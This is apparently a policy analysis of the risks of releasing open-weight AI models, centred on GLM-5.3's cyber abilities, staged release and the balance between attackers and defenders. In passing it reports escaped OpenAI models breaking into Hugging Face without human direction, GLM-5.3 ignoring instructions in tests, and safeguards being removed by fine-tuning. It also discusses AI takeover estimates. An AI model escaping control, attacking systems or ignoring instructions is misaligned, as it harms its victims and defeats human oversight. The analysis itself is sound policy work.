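GLM-5.3 partly did so. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the research organization Epoch AI puts it six to seven months behind the closed frontier on an index that combines several hacking tests. The lag can be shorter for a particular skill. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 nearly tied with Mythos Preview at building exploits, less than five months after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. Because AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, we can't tell from their figures whether the lag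 has grown since July. For general ability, Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

Release dates may also understate how far Chinese developers are behind American ones in what they can build. According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, the Chinese developer Z.ai probably publishes a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic often take months.

The lag between closed and open-weight models, which people sometimes cite as evidence that open-weight models add little risk, supports that conclusion only if attackers can use the better closed model. If the closed model's safeguards hold, the lag is the period when the capability is available only under supervision, and the open release ends that period. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. On that view, a shorter lag makes a release more dangerous, because fewer people have fixed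 their systems by the time it arrives.

### "Someone else will release it"

A developer may admit that its model is more capable than any already available for download, but argue that a rival will release an equally good one within months. The developer is then using expected models as the baseline, which is the most convenient choice for a developer that wants to publish.

Sometimes a developer has good reason to expect that a comparable model will soon be released. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced a two-week delay of GLM-5.3's weights on August 14, 2026, so the approximate release date was public. The delay was for testing, and the results might have changed Z.ai's plan. During those two weeks, a rival with an equally capable model could have argued that publishing it would bring the danger forward by only a few days, but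 publishing first would have given Z.ai less reason to take its own tests seriously.

Even a sound forecast doesn't reduce the marginal risk to zero. Suppose a model causes harm at a steady rate of h per month. With probability p, a rival publishes an equivalent after t months, and from then on the original release adds nothing. Otherwise the harm continues for T months, until defenses catch up:

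added harm = h × (p × t + (1 − p) × T)

If a rival is certain to publish in three months, the release adds three months of harm. Suppose instead that the rival has a 90% chance of publishing then, and that the release adds two years of harm if nobody else publishes. The expected addition is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 24 = 5.1 months of harm, nearly half of it from the 10% chance that nobody else would have published. If the rival's chance of publishing is 50%, the release adds 13.5 months. A developer using this argument therefore has to be very sure of its forecast, but it also has an incentive to be overconfident.

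A developer's forecast that others will release similar models can also help bring about those releases. If two companies each publish because they expect the other to, both can truthfully say that they added little, although neither model would be out if both had waited. The argument that others would publish anyway is strongest for a small developer whose choice influences no one else, and weakest for the leading open-weight developers, whose releases affect how soon others publish.

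### How small steps add up

The baseline also changes with each release, because the released model becomes part of what already exists. The next developer then has to justify only the difference between its model and the last one. Critics can object that each release in a long series may look harmless while the total risk keeps growing.

For example, in June 2026 GLM-5.2 became the best open-weight model at hacking, scoring 24% on ExploitBench in the joint UK AISI / CAISI assessment (21% in CAISI's own report). Kimi K3 followed in July with 32%. GLM-5.3 came at the end of August, and eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai measured its score at 54.4%. The best open-weight score rose by about 30 points in under three months, though the comparison is approximate because the testers differ.

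A rule could forbid any release that scores more than ten points above the best open-weight model already out. Kimi K3, at 8 points above, would pass, and GLM-5.3, at 22, would fail. But Z.ai could have got round the rule by publishing versions that scored 39%, 47% and 54% a few weeks apart, because each step would have been within the limit. A rule that permits a rise of e points per release permits a rise of n × e points in a year with n releases, and the developers decide what n is.

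A small gain in points can also bring a large increase in danger. Kimi K3 scored eight points higher than GLM-5.2 but produced no complete exploits on this test. Further up the same scale, a model begins to take over computers by itself. A rule that counts only points would give an eight-point gain the same weight in both ranges.

Defenders of marginal analysis have a good but limited answer. Nobody can recall the models already released, so blocking a slightly more capable one leaves the existing risk in place and forfeits the new model's benefits. Total risk also need not rise with capability. If software companies fix flaws faster than models get better at exploiting them, harm could stay level or fall even as each release is more capable than the last. That is why Kapoor and colleagues include the fifth step. But this answer depends on defenses improving between releases, and an analyst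 who assesses one release at a time has little reason to check whether they did.

A cumulative limit would prevent developers from passing by splitting a large improvement into several releases. A regulator would compare each model with the best open-weight model on a fixed date, rather than with its immediate predecessor. With June 2026 as the starting point and a limit of 25 points, Kimi K3 would pass and GLM-5.3 would fail, and publishing in stages would not change either result. However, developers would share the limit, so one company could use up most of it and leave the next blocked for a small improvement. A company in a country without the rule could also exceed the limit at any time.

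A fixed ceiling doesn't depend on what other models can do. A developer decides in advance not to publish any model that can, for example, carry out a particular kind of attack unaided. Rivals' releases don't raise the ceiling, and the developer can't get around it by predicting what rivals will do. But once an equally dangerous model is available everywhere, the ceiling still blocks new models that would add no risk. If the developer then makes an exception for models no more dangerous than those already released, it is back to judging marginal risk, and one reckless release is enough to raise the ceiling for everyone.

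Marginal risk is the right way to estimate what one release will change, but a poor way to limit a whole series of releases, because the series changes the baseline. A ceiling is better suited to limiting a series, and it is most valuable if set while the best open-weight models are still below it.

### Marginal risk in US policy

The US government adopted much of this reasoning early. In 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration delivered the report in July 2024. The report assessed open-weight models by their marginal risks and benefits, and found too little evidence either to restrict them then or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against set indicators and prepare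 to act if the risks grew. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

Current federal policy gives open-weight models less scrutiny before release than some closed ones. The White House has a new voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for hacking risk, but it reportedly so far does not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In terms of marginal risk, this is backwards, because a company can correct or withdraw a closed model after a bad review.

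The US government tests open-weight models. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 about three weeks after its release. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared on July 23, four days before Moonshot AI's planned deadline for publishing the weights. These assessments do part of what the 2024 report recommended by comparing each new model with closed and open ones. They don't specify what result should stop a release, and the most capable open-weight models currently come from Chinese companies, which the US government couldn't easily stop from releasing them.

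### When openness might reduce a larger risk

A finding of marginal risk doesn't settle whether to publish a model's weights. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework provides no way to weigh the added risk against the added benefits, or to count what the world loses when a developer withholds a model. The framework also leaves out dangers that nobody has foreseen.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, estimated in 2025 that open-weight models would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average if they could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He was comparing this with a world where only well-safeguarded closed models had that ability. Most of the figure comes from a small chance of a catastrophe. Covid killed around 30 million people, and he thought these models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by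 somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 deaths a year, so his total implies an increase nearer 0.3 points. He called the estimate very uncertain because it depends on how many reasonably competent people want to attempt such an attack.

If the bioweapons risk were the only consideration, he would oppose release. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the damage comes to between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year, and he doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of publishing the weights were that large. But he was more worried about AI systems escaping human control, which he gave a roughly 30% chance. Open weights let researchers outside the big companies retrain models and study their internals, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He concluded that open weights probably save more lives through these effects than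 they lose through the bioweapons risk.

The calculation depends heavily on how much open release changes the danger from AI, which nobody can measure. Greenblatt put expected deaths from AI takeover and other sources at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. To make up for 100,000 deaths, a year of open release has to reduce that danger by only about one part in 16,000. Extra safety research could plausibly achieve that, but open weights could just as plausibly increase the danger by the same amount, for example by helping more people build powerful AI sooner, and then the conclusion reverses. Greenblatt recognizes that effect and thinks it is probably harmful, though smaller than the benefits. Someone who considers a takeover very unlikely, or who expects governments and companies to handle the risk competently, has little reason to accept the deaths.

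He would not campaign for such releases, which he thought would be an aggressive step for a company to take on its own, but he also advised people whose main concern is loss of control not to campaign against them. He wanted developers to test for the danger, keep their published safety commitments and filter virology out of the training data, which he guessed might cut the risk to a half or a third. Better screening of synthetic DNA orders could, in his view, remove most of the risk at this level of capability. If companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models, much of the benefit he saw in open weights would disappear.

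Greenblatt thought that withholding weights becomes important at a higher level of capability. He would probably oppose publishing a model that could speed up progress in AI algorithms by around half, or one that could survive and copy itself without human help. He was somewhat less sure about models that could accelerate research into new biological weapons, but thought releasing them would probably also do more harm than good. Openly releasing any of these models would add to the larger danger that he hoped openness would reduce.

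## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Marginal risk concerns what a release adds for attackers, but their targets can download the same weights. A company's security team may use a model to find and fix a flaw before a criminal gang finds it. A release therefore reduces the effort needed for both attack and defense. The outcome depends on whose effort falls more, who acts first and how much one success is worth.

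For a criminal who wants money, an attack pays when

p × v > c

where p is the chance of success, v is what a success brings in and c is the cost of an attempt. Suppose a gang would spend $10,000 on each attempt to break into a company, with a one in ten chance of collecting $80,000. The expected takings are $8,000, so the gang doesn't try. A newly released model cuts the cost to $5,000, and the attacks begin to pay. If the company then uses the same model to halve the gang's chance of success, the expected takings drop to $4,000 and the attacks stop paying. The company ends up as safe as before, but the gang made money for as long as the company took to respond. With a prize of $8 million, the gang would have attacked throughout.

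### How the balance shifts as both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied what happens when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts. In their models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, these increases favor the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

Their cyberattack model concerns zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker has found and the defender hasn't. Suppose a system contains N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. Then

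expected zero-days = A × (1 − D/N)

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 20, the attacker can expect 16 zero-days, because the defender will have found about four of the same flaws. The expected number peaks at 25 when each side finds 50, then falls to 16 when each finds 80 and to zero when each finds all 100. The attacker's discoveries stay useful at low effort because the two sides mostly find different flaws, but at high effort the defender has found nearly all of them.

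Publishing a model that is good at finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe judged the short-term effect of such automated tools to be ambiguous. In the long run, they expected defenders to benefit, provided the tools find most flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

The ambiguity arises partly because attackers' and defenders' automated tools may find the same flaws. More overlap is better for the defender, and the overlap should be large when both sides use the same downloaded model. But defenders benefit only if someone runs the model for them. Much old software has no maintainer, so D stays near zero and every improvement in the tools helps the attacker.

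Timing can matter more than total effort. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and attackers and defenders find them independently. If attackers adopt a new model first and find 50 flaws while defenders find 10, attackers will have 45 zero-days on average. If defenders adopt it first and the numbers are reversed, attackers will have five.

The formula also assumes that a flaw disappears once the defender finds it. In practice a developer has to write a fix and users have to install it. If a share f of computers has the available fixes, the average number of flaws open to the attacker on each computer is

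A × (1 − f × D/N)

With f at 70%, the average computer still has 30 open flaws after both sides have found all 100, which is more than the peak of 25 in the original model. If fewer than half of the computers have the fixes, the number of open flaws never starts to fall, however good the tools become. Even this calculation is too favorable to defenders, because attackers can use a published fix to find where the flaw was, as Lee's Firefox tests demonstrated.

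### When published knowledge helps defenders

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes that attackers and defenders can use a new tool equally well. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined when that is likely to be true, asking whether publishing research that people could misuse, including trained models, helps attackers or defenders more.

Publication helps attackers less if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway or can't apply it. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to use the knowledge but not to have produced it themselves. For model weights, that zone includes everyone who can run a model but can't afford to train one. A high removal cost would exclude those who can run a model but can't remove its safeguards, until somebody shared a copy with the safeguards removed.

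Defenders benefit from publication if it gives them knowledge they didn't already have and can apply, and if it leads more people to work on a defense. An effective defense also has to exist and reach the people who need it at a tolerable cost.

Software flaws usually meet the last two conditions. Developers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. This is why computer security researchers have a strong tradition of publishing flaws, at least after the software's maker has had time to respond. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against assuming that the same reasoning applies to their work. They thought AI misuse would more often exploit social habits, which nobody can patch. In one early case, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. People recognize each other by voice, and giving that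 up would be disruptive even if everyone knew about the fraud.

Since then, AI models have become good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so part of the danger now lies in software security, the field where publication has the best record. But publishing a model is only partly like disclosing a flaw, because it gives everyone a way to find many flaws without telling any software maker which line of code to fix. Defenders benefit only when somebody runs the model on the right code and acts on the results.

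Fraud remains as hard to defend against as Shevlane and Dafoe feared. A model can help to detect machine-written text or speech, but an attacker can use the same detector to discard whatever it would catch. The developers of Grover, an early model for generating fake news, found that articles that had passed through their detection system were harder to detect. Screening every telephone call would require surveillance that most people wouldn't accept.

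### Software and pathogens

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that, if all met, make growing investment eventually favor the defender. They left attacks with pathogens to future work, but the conditions clearly fit biology badly in places.

| Condition | Software flaws | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| Full defense at one point stops an attack there | Yes, once users install the fix | Only if a vaccine or treatment exists and works |
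| Enough investment covers every point | Plausible, since a program has a finite number of flaws | Doubtful, since an attacker can choose among many pathogens |
| With less investment, some points stay open | Yes | Yes |
| The attack as a whole fails only if it fails at every point | Yes, though one break-in usually harms few victims | Yes, and one outbreak may harm millions |

The first two conditions make defense win eventually, but they are the ones in doubt for biology. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and there is still no vaccine for HIV. Even when a vaccine is possible, a model can speed up its design much more easily than its trials, manufacture and distribution, and someone planning an outbreak doesn't have to wait for any of those steps. The first Covid vaccines reached the public about a year after the virus appeared, which was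 exceptionally fast.

Knowledge that helps attackers may also be of little use to defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a uranium centrifuge, whose design doesn't help anyone build a better bomb shelter. Biology is a less extreme case, because understanding how a virus infects cells can help in treating it. But many protections against an unfamiliar disease, such as ventilation, stocks of masks and early detection, don't depend on knowing how to make the pathogen.

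Computer security and biology differ most in how much harm one success can do. If 1,000 people each have a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. For ordinary computer break-ins, that would mean one or two victims. For a contagious disease, one success could cause a pandemic, and better defenses the following year would not undo it. Software can also spread by itself. Shevlane and Dafoe mention the Morris worm, which a graduate student meant to be harmless but which proved far more virulent than he expected. Unlike patients, however, infected computers can be disconnected and rebuilt.

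Evidence about the cost of removing safeguards should count differently in cybersecurity and biology. If a model stripped of its safeguards is good at hacking, defenders can reduce the advantage it gives attackers, provided they move quickly. If it could help an amateur obtain a pandemic pathogen, defenders might not be able to reduce that advantage for years, so a developer would need a much stronger case for releasing the weights.

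### Defenders who meet a refusal

In cybersecurity, defenders can benefit from a model only if it carries out their requests. Attackers who download an open-weight model can remove its refusals, and terms of service don't constrain them. Defenders who follow the rules often rely on closed models, whose safeguards may block their requests as suspected attacks.

Safeguards blocked defenders' work at Hugging Face in July 2026, when escaped OpenAI models broke into the company's systems. The attack began with a malicious dataset and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the security team wanted AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first tried leading models through their commercial interfaces. The analysis required submitting the attacker's actual commands and programs, and the providers'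 safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, identifies the models that blocked the work as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

The team switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines, so none of the stolen credentials in the log left the company. Using the model, the team took hours instead of the usual days to reconstruct the sequence of events, work out which passwords and keys the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

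Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model tested and ready on their own hardware before an attack. It adds that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The company's business is sharing open models, so it had an interest in telling this story, but the difficulty it describes is real, because a request to explain a malicious program looks much the same whether an attacker or a defender sends it.

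The Hugging Face case is better evidence for releasing weights than for keeping safeguards cheap to remove. Hugging Face names Z.ai's official release as the model it used, so the model's refusals evidently didn't get in the way. If they had, the time needed to remove them would have mattered more than the money. Removing refusals from a model like GLM-5.3 can take more than a day even with dozens of chips, and a team responding to a break-in can't wait that long, though an attacker can. Training that makes refusals harder to remove could therefore hurt an unprepared defender more than a patient attacker. The defender could instead download a copy with the refusals already removed, but would then be exposing the company's passwords to a model modified by a stranger.

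GLM-5.2, the model that helped, was also well short of the most dangerous model available today. It built no complete exploits in the Japanese institute's test, but it could read an attacker's log. If a model at that level is good enough for most investigations, the case is a stronger reason to publish models like GLM-5.2 than to publish GLM-5.3. Providers of closed models could also narrow the gap by verifying security teams in advance and relaxing the filters for them. That would solve the problem of refusals, but a company would still have to send its secrets to someone else's servers.

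Some defenders could not have done what Hugging Face did. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Few companies have staff who know how to run a model that large. A small hospital is more likely to depend on a security firm, so open weights would help it only if that firm used them.

### Attackers whom nobody watches

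The security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks that running a model privately helps attackers, apart from anything the model can do, because no company keeps a record of their use. Until June 2026, Saxe argues, criminals who wanted the best AI had to use a company's servers. They could open fake accounts and word their requests carefully, but if the company later discovered them, defenders could learn their methods, goals and targets from its records. He believes this risk held back many attackers. GLM-5.2 removed that risk, because a group could run the model on eight chips in a warehouse and fine-tune away its refusals.

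*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation that Anthropic uncovered after noticing suspicious use of its own model in mid-September 2025. Monitoring didn't deter the spies from using a closed model, but it did expose them, and other defenders could learn from the published account how such an operation works. If the spies had used downloaded weights, no provider would have been able to notice the activity.

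Saxe identifies a harm that comparisons of ability leave out. An open-weight model that is slightly worse than the best closed ones may still make defenders worse off, because providers can no longer observe the attackers who switch to it. The cost of removing safeguards has little bearing on this. Even if nobody could remove GLM-5.2's refusals, an attacker who got around them with a carefully worded request would leave no record with a provider.

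It is hard to say how many attackers have switched. Axios reported in June 2026 that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint, who described those discussions, also said that much of the AI-made malware found in real attacks wasn't very good. He thought criminals wanted to use AI on a large scale but didn't yet have the skill.

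Saxe would rather spread powerful models among defenders as fast as possible, even if some attackers also get access, than have governments try to keep the models away from attackers. He criticizes the restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview for keeping a closely watched model from people who could use it. He also claims that defenders have fixed flaws found by AI much faster than attackers have exploited new ones. He made that claim before GLM-5.3 came out, so it needs checking against what has happened since.

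### What the record of attacks shows

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, gave the best-known reply to warnings about GLM-5.3. According to a summary on Donweb's blog, he argued on October 6, 2026 that the case for banning open models is weaker because no serious attack has been publicly tied to GLM-5.3.

Later that month he began to reconsider. A series of disclosures of critical flaws, including one called PHP2Shell and another in the software platform GitLab, became known as "Black October". On the October 25 podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026), Lambert and his colleague Florian Brand asked whether they had been wrong about open-weight models and cybersecurity. Five days later, Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) described the disclosures as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialize. He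 took reports that the specialists who respond to attacks were overstretched as a sign that the system was working.

Disclosures are ambiguous evidence because a flaw that a defender finds and reports adds to the count of known flaws but also makes the software safer once users update. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, a steep rise in discoveries shows that both sides are moving along the curve but gives little indication of whether they have passed the peak. Lambert expects the rise to take a long time to level off, which suggests that the peak may still be ahead.

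Lambert also mentions a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October. He treats it as weak evidence that newly found flaws are causing new harm, because the cryptocurrency industry has a long history of hacks. The theft would be relevant to open weights only if investigators found that the thieves had used an open-weight model.

The lack of a confirmed case is reassuring only to the extent that investigators were likely to find one. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that somebody used GLM-5.3 in a serious attack during its first month. If investigators would have publicly identified the model in 80% of such cases, hearing nothing should lower your estimate to about 17%. If they would have identified it in only 10%, your estimate should fall only to about 47%.

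The Hugging Face case suggests that the lower figure is closer to the truth. The company carefully analyzed thousands of recorded actions, but when it published its account on July 16, it still didn't know which model had attacked it, or even whether the model was closed or open-weight. The answer became public because a company had records of what its own models had done, and OpenAI (2026) has since described the incident as arising from a model evaluation. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) adds that no human directed the attack. If a criminal had launched the same attack from a private copy of GLM-5.3, the victim might never have learned which model was responsible.

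Lambert's observation is stronger as evidence about the total damage. A victim may not know what tool an attacker used, but usually notices when computers stop working or money disappears. If GLM-5.3 had let thousands of amateurs break into companies, the number of victims would have jumped within weeks, whether or not anyone identified the model. This reasoning doesn't cover spying that goes unnoticed, or skilled groups that used the model to do somewhat more of what they already did. Better evidence would be figures that don't depend on identifying the model, such as the number of ransom payments or the time between the release of a fix and the first attack on the flaw.

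The absence of attacks is even weaker evidence in biology. Very few people attempt a biological attack in any year, so several years without one would be likely even if a model had doubled the danger.

### The case for open defensive tools

*Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei urges caution. Both companies have money at stake. Supporters of Huang's position, including the companies behind the open letter that Microsoft published, argue that broad access favors defenders. Z.ai made the same argument when it announced GLM-5.3, saying that if attackers have open tools, the world also needs "an open shield", according to Axios.

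Part of the argument is that restriction no longer works. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads the warning as an admission that governments can't confine AI's cyberattack abilities to well-meaning users. If attackers will have these abilities anyway, it makes sense to equip every defender, including those no company would choose for a restricted program. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that efforts to keep models from attackers may also divert money and attention from repairing weak infrastructure.

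But some of these defensive benefits don't require published weights. Along with GLM-5.3, Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for flaws with a GLM model if their maintainers wanted it. A company can provide such scans as a hosted service because the code is already public. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview without publishing its weights, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Open weights have a clearer advantage when the material is secret, as it was at Hugging Face, or when a defender can't rely on a provider's permission.

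Defenders also have to repair the flaws they find. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* notes that Anthropic has said securing critical infrastructure may take years, while AI abilities advance within months. A power company that can shut down its control systems for updates only once a year gains little from a model that finds a new flaw every day. An attacker with the same model can use each flaw until the next shutdown. For such a company, broad access favors the defense only if it comes with the money and staff to make repairs faster.

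## Staged release and what it assumes

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can give defenders time to prepare through staged release, which means widening access in steps and deciding before each step whether to proceed. The weights come last because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a developer can always publish them later but can't undo their publication.

A delay can reduce harm in two ways. First, the developer may learn something that leads it to change or cancel the release. That requires early use to reveal how people will misuse the model later, and the developer to be willing to stop. Second, defenders may use the time to fix weaknesses that people could use the model to attack. This helps only if they work fast enough and nobody else publishes an equally capable model first.

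### From smaller models to guarded ones

OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, a text generator announced in February 2019. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it first published only the smallest of four versions, with about 120 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two Brown University graduates had already published their own copy of the full model in August, after spending what they estimated was about $50,000 on computing.

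Before releasing the full GPT-2, OpenAI released the weights of weaker versions, which people could modify freely. Developers now tend to give early users the full model, but through a hosted service or partner program that the developer controls. Misuse of the small GPT-2 in May was roughly like misuse of the large one in November, only less effective. But someone using a hosted model today faces refusals, filters and company record-keeping, all of which can disappear when the weights are released.

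Some stages fall in between. A company can let customers fine-tune a model that stays on its servers, or give approved researchers the weights. Weights shared this way can easily leak. Meta restricted its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted the weights online within about a week. A developer could also publish most of a model and keep a few of its layers on a server, so that nobody can run it without the company. Casper and colleagues note that the constant exchange of data makes this option slower, and that attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers.

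Until recently, few developers of open-weight models wrote about staged release. Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged deployment in the documentation for 16 prominent models, most of them from 2025, though a developer may use stages without describing them. In the summer of 2026, a Chinese developer staged the release of a model that was unusually good at hacking.

### The release of GLM-5.3

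Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026), the company said it wanted to strengthen the safeguards first because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. Axios reports that Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws in controlled environments, but its skill at exploiting them grew faster than the company expected.

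Z.ai gave a group of launch partners access first and promised to expand it "through a consistent and responsible process", Baptista and Chen report. The company planned to limit the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users. On August 17 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the launch page and warned that open-weight models with such cybersecurity skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

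Z.ai published the weights of a smaller related model, GLM-5.3-Flash, before the two weeks were up. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported on August 27 that the model had been available anonymously on public platforms under the name Ox Alpha. The main model's weights followed on August 28, 14 days after the launch, and copies without the safeguards appeared within days.

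Once the weights were public, verification no longer protected anything in the model. Z.ai had acknowledged at launch that it could not control how people changed or used the model. The licence requires a security review, but a report on the Chinese news site ifeng indicates that this applies only to organizations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model to others as a service. The review would therefore cover the largest cloud companies but not anyone likely to attack them.

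Outsiders learned most of what they know about the model's abilities after the weights came out. The US government's testing center published its assessment 20 days after the release, Anthropic published its own after 32 days, and Irregular's results appeared after two months. In tests separate from the simulated attacks, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, AsiaOne reports. Z.ai may have known some of this in August, but its model card, the description that accompanies the weights, lists scores on 16 benchmarks and no results from the safety evaluation.

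### What early users can reveal

Suppose a company offers a model as a hosted service for a month. It records 20 attempts at serious misuse, and the model's refusals stop 15 of them. Five successes among many thousands of customers look reassuring, so the company publishes the weights.

The company would have those same records if only 20 people wanted to misuse the model and all of them tried, or if 200 wanted to but 180 stayed away because the company could identify them. It therefore can't tell from them whether the number of people misusing the model without hindrance will rise from five to 20 or from five to 200 once a stripped copy is in circulation.

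If removing the safeguards were very expensive, most later users would still face the refusals, and the hosted month would be a better guide to what happens after release. When removal is cheap, the company has observed the model with safeguards but is in effect about to release it without them. Tamper-resistant training would only partly help, because the 180 who stayed away were avoiding the company's records, not its refusals.

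Announcing the release date weakens the evidence further. An attacker who knew on August 14 that the weights were due in two weeks had little reason to try anything on Z.ai's servers, since anyone patient enough to plan a serious attack could wait for the weights.

A hosted fine-tuning service comes closer to the conditions after release, since customers can train away the refusals while the developer watches what they do next. Casper and colleagues add that a developer using such a service as a release stage will usually want to leave the training data unrestricted. Malicious customers then have little reason to disguise what they are doing, and the developer sees more realistic misuse. Leaving the data unrestricted exposes the public to some of the harm that the stage is supposed to prevent, although the developer can still close accounts. The service also can't attract people who avoid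 being watched.

Developers learn more from early stages about the model than about its future users. Partners paid to attack the system will find out what the model can do, and the developer can remove the safeguards from a copy and test it without involving the public. Early users may also find ways around the refusals that the developer missed. But a low count of abuse during an early stage should carry almost no weight.

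### Whether the developer would stop

A test can prevent harm only if some result would lead the developer to delay or cancel the release. No such result is on record for Z.ai. In its launch announcement, quoted by noze, the company wrote "We will release the weights in two weeks after launch". It therefore committed to a date before the extra tests were finished, and it released the weights on exactly that date.

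Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, write that the company published the weights only once the safety evaluations and preparations were complete, and they present the release as an example for others. Their framework calls for suspending a release when a model crosses one of its red lines. The tests may have gone well, but because the company ran them itself, didn't publish them, and released the weights on the scheduled day, outsiders can't tell whether it would have gone ahead regardless of the results.

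Stopping would also have hurt the developer. GLM-5.3 was tied with Kimi K3 as the best open-weight model on a widely followed index of general ability, a position that can be lost in weeks, and customers had been promised the weights. DeepSeek's new policy of approving hosted service and open release separately at least means that someone in the company has to approve the open release.

In July 2026, the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab set out a more flexible policy in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company can first offer a model to a limited group through a hosted service, then open it to monitored public use, and eventually release the weights. Along the way, vetted defenders may fine-tune the model and vetted researchers may examine its internals. At each step, the company is to choose the most open option that the evidence supports. The last step isn't automatic, and a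 model held back now may become safe to release later, once defenses have improved.

Thinking Machines' policy addresses the cost of removing safeguards more directly than Z.ai's announcement did. The company writes that refusals cannot count as a durable safeguard in an open-weight release. Before publishing its models Inkling and Inkling-Small, it trained versions of both to comply with harmful requests and tested them on weapons and hacking tasks. It also gave four outside organizations early access for testing. Neither the modified versions nor the outside tests showed abilities much beyond those of existing open-weight models, so the company released the weights.

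That was an easy case, because the company itself says neither model is among the most capable. The policy does not specify what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or what change in capability should halt the process. Thinking Machines promises stop conditions in a later, more detailed framework. Until it publishes them, the main difference between its approach and Z.ai's is that Thinking Machines has not promised a date.

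### What defenders could do in two weeks

When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it also opened a public register of security flaws. eWeek counts 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. Z.ai credits its GLM models in general rather than GLM-5.3 alone, and noze found that other organizations had submitted most of the entries. The company Clouditera Security submitted 1,364 of them, or 56%, and two university laboratories submitted another 537.

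On August 18, ten days before the weights came out, 53 of the findings were public and 2,383 were still under embargo, which means they were kept secret by agreement, normally until a fix is ready. Z.ai rated 1,097 of the total as critical or high in severity. According to noze's description, the register counts public flaws but not fixes, so the number repaired by August 28 has to be estimated from similar programs.

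The best comparison comes from Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to search open-source software and reports what they find to its maintainers. A post on the security mailing list archived by Openwall (2026) records the count from May 22, about six weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Anthropic (2026) gives the count for November 2.

| Program and date | Projects | Flaws | Known to be patched | Source |
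|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 22 | 281 | 1,596 reported | 97 (6%) | Openwall |
| Z.ai, August 18 | 269 | 2,436 listed | No count | noze |
| Anthropic, November 2 | 680 | 5,087 reported | 629 (12%) | Anthropic |

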